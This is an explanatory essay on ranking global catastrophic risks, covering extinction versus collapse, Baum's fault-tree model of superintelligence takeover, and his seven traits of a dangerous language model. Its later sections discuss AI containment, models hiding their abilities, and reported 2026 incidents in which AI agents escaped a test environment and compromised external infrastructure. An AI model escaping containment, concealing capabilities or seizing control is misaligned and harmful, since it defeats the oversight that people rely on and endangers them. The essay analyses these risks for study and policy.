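At even odds of recovery, a collapse is half as bad as extinction. That is far from Parfit's picture, yet A is still clearly the better choice in this example. More generally, for a measure against collapse to be the better choice, it has to cut the probability of collapse by more than 1/(1 − r) times as much as an equally expensive measure cuts the probability of extinction. The factor is 2 if r is 0.5, 10 if r is 0.9 and 100 if r is 0.99. Factors of 2 or even 10 may be realistic, because few catastrophes would kill everyone and there may be much more collapse risk to remove. Claim B could therefore be right even if recovery is fairly likely.

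The calculation also depends on what A does. A might be a refuge that keeps a few people alive through a catastrophe without saving civilization. It would then turn extinction into collapse, and its benefit would be only r times as large. With r at 0.5, A would be worth 0.25 points, less than the 0.30 from B, C and D. Whether survivors can rebuild therefore matters especially to people who favour refuges as protection against extinction.

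A delay in recovery matters much less than the chance of no recovery. In the earlier example of cubic growth, a million-year delay reduced the long-term value of civilization by about 0.3%. At even odds of recovery, including that reduction raises the loss from a collapse from 50% to 50.15% of the loss from extinction.

### When the ranking matters

All this assumes that people care about the distant future, and many do not. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (2015), Baum accepts the argument from the distant future but asks how much practical action depends on it. He cites a study in which people discounted lives saved 100 years later at 8% a year. At that rate, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 2,200 a century from now.

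For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people is almost as bad as one that kills everyone, and both are worth preventing. Parfit saw a large gap between the two. Baum finds that almost all the identifiable risk comes from catastrophes that could happen in the near future. The exceptions include the warming of the Sun and the danger of sending messages to very distant extraterrestrials. Most measures to reduce the risk therefore have near-term benefits, and many have other advantages.

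Baum also finds that this approach has limits. Some measures that require large sacrifices, such as giving up a promising technology, imposing aggressive quarantines or building advanced refuges, may be justifiable only by their benefits in the far future. Supporters of such measures have to ask whether extinction is much worse than collapse.

Cremer and Kemp question whether anyone can answer this, because they think researchers do not understand society and the Earth system well enough to separate existential catastrophes from other global ones. Disasters interact with existing weaknesses and with people's responses, and failures can spread from one system to another. They argue that researchers should ask how much climate change raises the overall likelihood of extinction in a given state of the world, and by what routes. They consider it naive to ask whether climate change would kill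 everyone by itself.

This supports GCRI's refusal to dismiss catastrophes that leave survivors, but it also makes r very hard to estimate. Anyone who divides a budget between preventing extinction and preventing collapse is still acting on some view of how severe one is relative to the other, even if they never estimate r.

Cremer and Kemp's second objection is to claim B itself. They see no reason why people who value virtue, freedom or equality should abhor a long-term future without industry. In the calculation above, such a future is nearly worthless because it would contain much less total welfare than a civilization spread across the cosmos. Someone who rejects that standard might regard a lasting agricultural society as a modest loss, or no loss at all, and so consider extinction much worse than collapse. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, by contrast, thinks extinction would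 be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it would cause, not because it would prevent future people from existing. On her account, a catastrophe that killed 99% of people could be about as bad as extinction.

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the probability of catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. They also want ordinary citizens to deliberate on which risks to accept. Separating the questions could let researchers study the odds of recovery without first agreeing on values, though ranking extinction against collapse depends on both the odds and the values.

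### Influence on longtermist priorities

There is little evidence that GCRI's argument changed longtermist priorities, though the 2019 paper did receive public attention. According to Baum's website, the BBC covered it in an article on short-termism in February 2019. The philosopher John Danaher interviewed Baum about it on a podcast, and in April BBC Future published an article by Baum on how catastrophes can change the course of humanity. This coverage doesn't show that any funder or organisation acted on the paper's ideas.

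The scholarly record shows more clearly that researchers know Baum's work. For *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues searched an open database for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and selected 1,105 for review. Baum and David Denkenberger, who works on food supplies after catastrophes, had written the most. Baum was also the dominant author among the field's foundational texts. But based on citations and the database's relevance scores, Jehn and colleagues judged Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković the most influential.

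They summarise Baum's 2015 paper and the 2019 paper in one sentence about which measures need a long-term justification. That sentence does not mention the comparison between extinction and collapse. They cover GCRI's wider approach somewhat better, citing Sepasspour's 2023 report for its warning against studying hazards in isolation.

Longtermists had other sources for the same idea. Baum and colleagues credit Bostrom and the philosopher Nick Beckstead with arguing in 2013 for attention to any catastrophe that does lasting harm. In *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney lists both as proponents of longtermism, along with Tyler Cowen, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill. He lists nobody from GCRI, but the list is a short footnote and so is weak evidence that GCRI had little influence. The argument could also have spread informally. Two of the 2019 paper's authors, Stuart Armstrong and Anders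 Sandberg, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a centre of research on existential risk.

Similar conclusions do not prove influence either. Like GCRI, Cremer and Kemp criticise the sharp line between existential and other catastrophes, but they cite nothing by Baum. They also call for a more diverse field, and GCRI published a statement in favour of pluralism in March 2022. According to Baum's website, however, GCRI wrote the statement to accompany a paper by Andrea Owe on space expansion.

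*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) comes closer to the subject of trajectories. It argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and it divides the value of an action x into two parts:

Gain = (Pₓ − P_b) · K_b + Pₓ · (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript b marks a baseline in which the money or time goes to waste. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the future if people avoid it.

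In one of the article's examples, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. With K_b set to 1, the lower risk contributes 0.01 and the lost value contributes −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Bostrom's rule favours the world government despite the negative total.

Like GCRI's work, the article deals with changes to civilization's long-term trajectory, but its argument is based on values and institutions that could become permanent rather than on survivors failing to rebuild.

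## How much weight AI should get among catastrophic risks

A takeover by artificial superintelligence might leave no survivors to rebuild, so the odds of recovery matter less for AI than for most other threats. The likelihood of a takeover is harder to assess. Barrett and Baum (2016) approached this problem in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* with a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

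In Barrett and Baum's scenario, people build an AI that can improve itself. Each version designs a more capable one until the result has a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world completely. The tree has two branches, and a catastrophe requires both. The AI must gain this advantage, and it must then act unsafely. Each branch has three conditions. Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they think rigorous estimates would take much more research. The figures below are therefore invented.

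| Branch | Condition | Probability if all the earlier conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gains a decisive advantage | Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence | 0.9 |
| | People build an AI that can start the process | 0.5 |
| | Containment fails | 0.6 |
| The AI acts unsafely | People fail to make its goals safe | 0.5 |
| | The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.8 |
| | Nothing deters it from acting unsafely | 0.9 |

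Containment here means any restriction that keeps an AI from gaining the advantage, either by limiting its self-improvement or by limiting what the finished superintelligence can do. All six conditions must hold, so the probabilities multiply:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.097

The result is about 10%. Each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions already hold, because some of the failures would tend to occur together. If an AI improved itself too quickly for people to intervene, they would struggle both to contain it and to correct its goals. An analyst who judged each condition in isolation could therefore get a figure much too low. The result of a long chain also depends heavily on the analyst's general optimism or pessimism. Six conditions at 0.5 each give 1.6%, and six at 0.9 give 53%.

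The tree is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. Halving any one of the six probabilities halves the total, so a planner can look for the one that is easiest to halve. Barrett and Baum consider several measures, including setting up boards to review risky projects, supporting safety research and enhancing human abilities. They warn that some could backfire. For example, enhanced humans might build unsafe AI.

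Even the structure of the tree is uncertain in places. People could try to make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, while it does so, or both. Barrett and Baum did not know whether one successful attempt would be enough, so they labelled that part of the diagram "AND/OR?". If each attempt independently has a 0.5 chance of failing, the probability that the goals end up unsafe is 0.25 if one success is enough and 0.75 if both are necessary. In the example above, the total would be 4.9% or 14.6%, respectively.

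Barrett and Baum also assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. A reader who disagrees can take the probability of catastrophe from the first branch alone, which is 27% with the invented figures.

### How expert disagreement changes the estimate

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) applied the model to a dispute between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is more optimistic about how advanced AI would behave. Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether humans can evaluate an AI's values, whether humans can give it values they would consider desirable, and whether it could develop such values by itself.

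The study found that differences between experts can greatly change the estimated risk. For example, two imaginary experts might agree on four of the invented inputs but disagree on the other two, which concern the AI's goals. A pessimist who puts those two at 0.9 and 0.95 gets a total risk of about 21%, while an optimist who puts them at 0.2 and 0.3 gets 1.5%. Averaging their totals gives about 11%, but averaging their inputs first gives about 8%. An analyst therefore has to decide how to combine the experts' estimates as well as which experts to ask.

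Baum and colleagues also used the model to study confinement, a form of containment built into the AI itself. How strict confinement should be depends on the balance between the first two points of dispute. Strict confinement could give people a chance to evaluate an AI's values before it can do harm. However, Goertzel and a coauthor have argued that an AI would sometimes be safer if it were connected to the world. If they are right, strict confinement could make good values harder to achieve.

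### The launch decision

Agreement on the probability of an AI catastrophe would not settle how much weight AI should get because, as Barrett and Baum point out, a superintelligence that turned out well could help with other global catastrophic risks. In a 2014 article, Baum used the term "the great downside dilemma" for choices about a technology that promises great benefits but might destroy civilization.

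Suppose that the other risks add up to 15% if nobody launches a superintelligence, and that a safe superintelligence would cut them to 1%. Let q be the probability that the launch itself causes a catastrophe. The total risk after a launch is then

q + (1 − q) × 0.01

This is below 15% only if q is below about 14%.

The fault tree's 10% is the wrong figure for this test, although it seems to pass, because it includes the chance that superintelligence is impossible and the chance that nobody builds it. Developers deciding whether to launch a working system can rule out both. If the probabilities that superintelligence is possible and that someone builds it are set to 1, the same tree gives about 22%, and launching would raise the total risk.

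There are also better options than launching now or never launching. The following table adds two, again with invented figures. In the third row, developers wait until the risk from launching has fallen to 5%, with a 2% chance of another catastrophe while they wait.

| Choice | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 22% |
| Never launch | 15% |
| Wait, then launch | 8% |
| Never launch, and halve the other risks | 7.5% |

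Superintelligence could make the world safer, but so could ordinary work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. The more that work reduces those risks, the less there is to gain from a risky launch of superintelligence.

The 14% threshold is also based on counting all catastrophes as equally bad. If an AI catastrophe would mean extinction, while survivors of the others would have even odds of recovery, the other catastrophes count for half as much and the threshold drops to about 7%. But a single developer may not have the option of "never launch". If a rival would launch anyway, the developer has to compare its own launch with the rival's.

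People disagree about how much waiting would help. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a tentative estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In that estimate, the risk of AI takeover falls from about 45% to about 7% as political will increases, partly because greater political will allows more time for safety work. Greenblatt now expects a smaller reduction.

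Waiting can also be dangerous, depending on how governments enforce it. In 2023, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a worldwide moratorium, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres that broke it. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, objects that this could increase the risk of nuclear war because some major AI developers are based in nuclear-armed states.

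### Seven characteristics of a dangerous AI

Baum wrote that article because large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were arguably the first real AI systems to raise serious fears of a takeover. The fault tree dealt with a hypothetical AI that improves itself. The 2024 framework also covers a slower route, in which people gradually hand over the economy to many connected AI systems until they can no longer regain control.

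Baum drew on earlier research, mainly Bostrom's, to list seven characteristics that an AI might need to cause a takeover catastrophe. He then compared the language models of the time with each one.

| Characteristic | Baum's assessment in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Increasing its own intelligence | Some success in narrow areas, but human engineers and large investments drove progress |
| Strategizing | Poor, even on basic planning tasks |
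| Manipulating people | Some ability to deceive, shown mostly in limited settings |
| Hacking | Useful to human hackers, but far from the autonomous operations a takeover may need |
| Developing technology | Helpful to scientists, but prone to inventing false results |
| Economic productivity | Could make workers more productive, but too unreliable to run the whole economy |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear |

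The first six determine whether an AI could take over, and the seventh determines whether it would do so with catastrophic results. The risk is the product of the two probabilities:

R = P(able to take over) × P(catastrophe, if able)

Baum judged the first probability to be low, perhaps very low, but gave no number. He did not set it at zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, researchers might be wrong about what a takeover requires, and a deceptive model might hide what it can do.

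On his website, Baum summarises the article as finding that the models "fell short across all seven", but the article is less definite about the seventh. A model built to predict text might in theory seize resources to predict text better. Or it might understand too little of the world to form such a plan, in which case it probably could not take over anyway.

The finding describes models of the GPT-4 generation and is now out of date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* cites two studies which found that the capabilities of leading models have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, the models of December 2026 would be more than 100 times as capable, on the studies' measures, as those Baum assessed. These measures do not show how close a model is to being able to take over, but a gap that looked large in 2024 may be much smaller now.

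The change is clearest in hacking. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans (FAS, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

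Baum had doubted that models could go from helping human hackers to running such operations themselves. These incidents remove much of that doubt.

A containment failure alone is not evidence that a model aims to take over the world. But Baum's definition does not require that aim, because catastrophe could be a by-product of some other goal.

The first characteristic has changed too. Baum wrote in 2024 that he would be much more concerned if existing language models did most of the leading research on new ones. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. His article recommended watching the seven characteristics and taking stronger measures if they increased. By that test, the case for stronger measures is much better in late 2026 than it was in 2024, even for someone who still thinks a takeover is unlikely.

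### Baum's later view and the case for short timelines

Baum has remained sceptical that an AI takeover is imminent. In *Parsing AI risk in early 2025* (April 2025), he noted that experts disagreed sharply and based his doubts on the "bags of heuristics" theory, which holds that language models solve problems with a very large collection of rules of thumb and have no general understanding of the world. If the theory is right, they might fail badly in unfamiliar situations, and they would face many of those in a takeover.

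The theory is a reason to doubt that progress will continue to superintelligence. It is less reassuring about abilities that models have already demonstrated, because hacking does the same harm even if the attacker relied on rules of thumb.

*AI risk and strategy, early 2026* (April 2026) describes a year of mixed progress and sets out a strategy for the difficult politics of the United States. Baum's *Reflections on mid-2026 AI-cyber risk and governance*, from July, discusses the recent security incidents and the government's response. Companies with early access to Mythos had warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and officials had shown interest in acting. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue that governments will find it harder to improvise a response to future AI risks.

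That month, Baum's website still described an imminent AI takeover as unlikely, with "some worrying uncertainty". Even so, he welcomed public opposition to data centres the same month, partly because it was hurting AI companies' business models.

In *The Problem* (2024), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They argue that AI that can do anything a human can do seems within reach after recent progress in machine learning. Progress can also become self-reinforcing if AI does AI research, much as in Barrett and Baum's scenario.

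MIRI's research scientists predict an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose earlier work was a source for Baum's slower takeover scenario, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

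In the fault tree, a short timeline mainly affects the first two conditions. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is possible and that people will soon build it would raise the invented total from 10% to 22%. The remaining conditions concern containment and goals, which a forecast of capabilities does not settle. But a short timeline leaves less time to work on both, so they may also become more likely to fail.

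### Ranking the risks by number

Some authors have put a number on each risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe within a century and attributed more than half of it to AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The table gives their median answers.

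| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All risks | 17% | 6% | 1% |

AI comes first in every column, but the order can change with the definition of catastrophe. When the tournament's organisers asked about events that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters put nuclear war at 4% and AI at about 2%. On experts' advice, the organisers did not ask about the risk of catastrophe or extinction from climate change, because its effects would be too slow to meet that definition. People who worry about lasting collapse as well as extinction may therefore need a different ranking.

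These estimates also predate the AI models that worry people now, and forecasters still disagree after more discussion. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. A budget based on the first figure would give AI far more weight than one based on the second.

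In 2024, RAND assessed six threats, from supervolcanoes to AI, and concluded that global catastrophic risk would probably increase over the coming decade. Such a judgement can guide policy without a ranking of the threats.

GCRI has used numbers where there is some history to draw on. Its 2018 model of the probability of nuclear war covers 14 scenarios and 60 past incidents. Baum suspects that there may be no experts on some questions about future AI, such as how likely a language model is to cause a takeover. If he is right, surveying more people would make the average estimate more precise but no more reliable.

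Baum had discussed the general problem of quantifying existential risk in 2020, in a reply to Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox, who had compared ten methods. He found that the best methods were also the hardest to implement. Asking people for a number is quick, but a detailed model takes years to build, and a small institute can build only a few. He also argued that decision-makers do not always need the probability. That is true for decisions about food stocks, but AI developers cannot sensibly decide whether to launch a system without some view of q.

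A risk should not be left out just because it is uncertain. In a 2024 article on climate change, Baum counts it as a global catastrophic risk partly because nobody knows exactly how severe it will be or how much damage civilization can withstand before the result is a global catastrophe.

Suppose that the best guess for the damage is 40 on some scale and the best guess for the threshold is 60. If both guesses were certain, there would be no risk of catastrophe. But if the damage could be 20, 40 or 60 and the threshold 50, 60 or 70, with all nine combinations equally likely, the damage would reach the threshold in two of them, a 22% chance.

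The same reasoning applies to AI, where experts disagree even more. It supports including both risks but doesn't show how to divide money between them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who until recently worried more about climate change than about AI, argues for working on AI in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He calculates that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. But an equal cut from preventing a pandemic would be worth as much, so the choice still depends on what each would cost.
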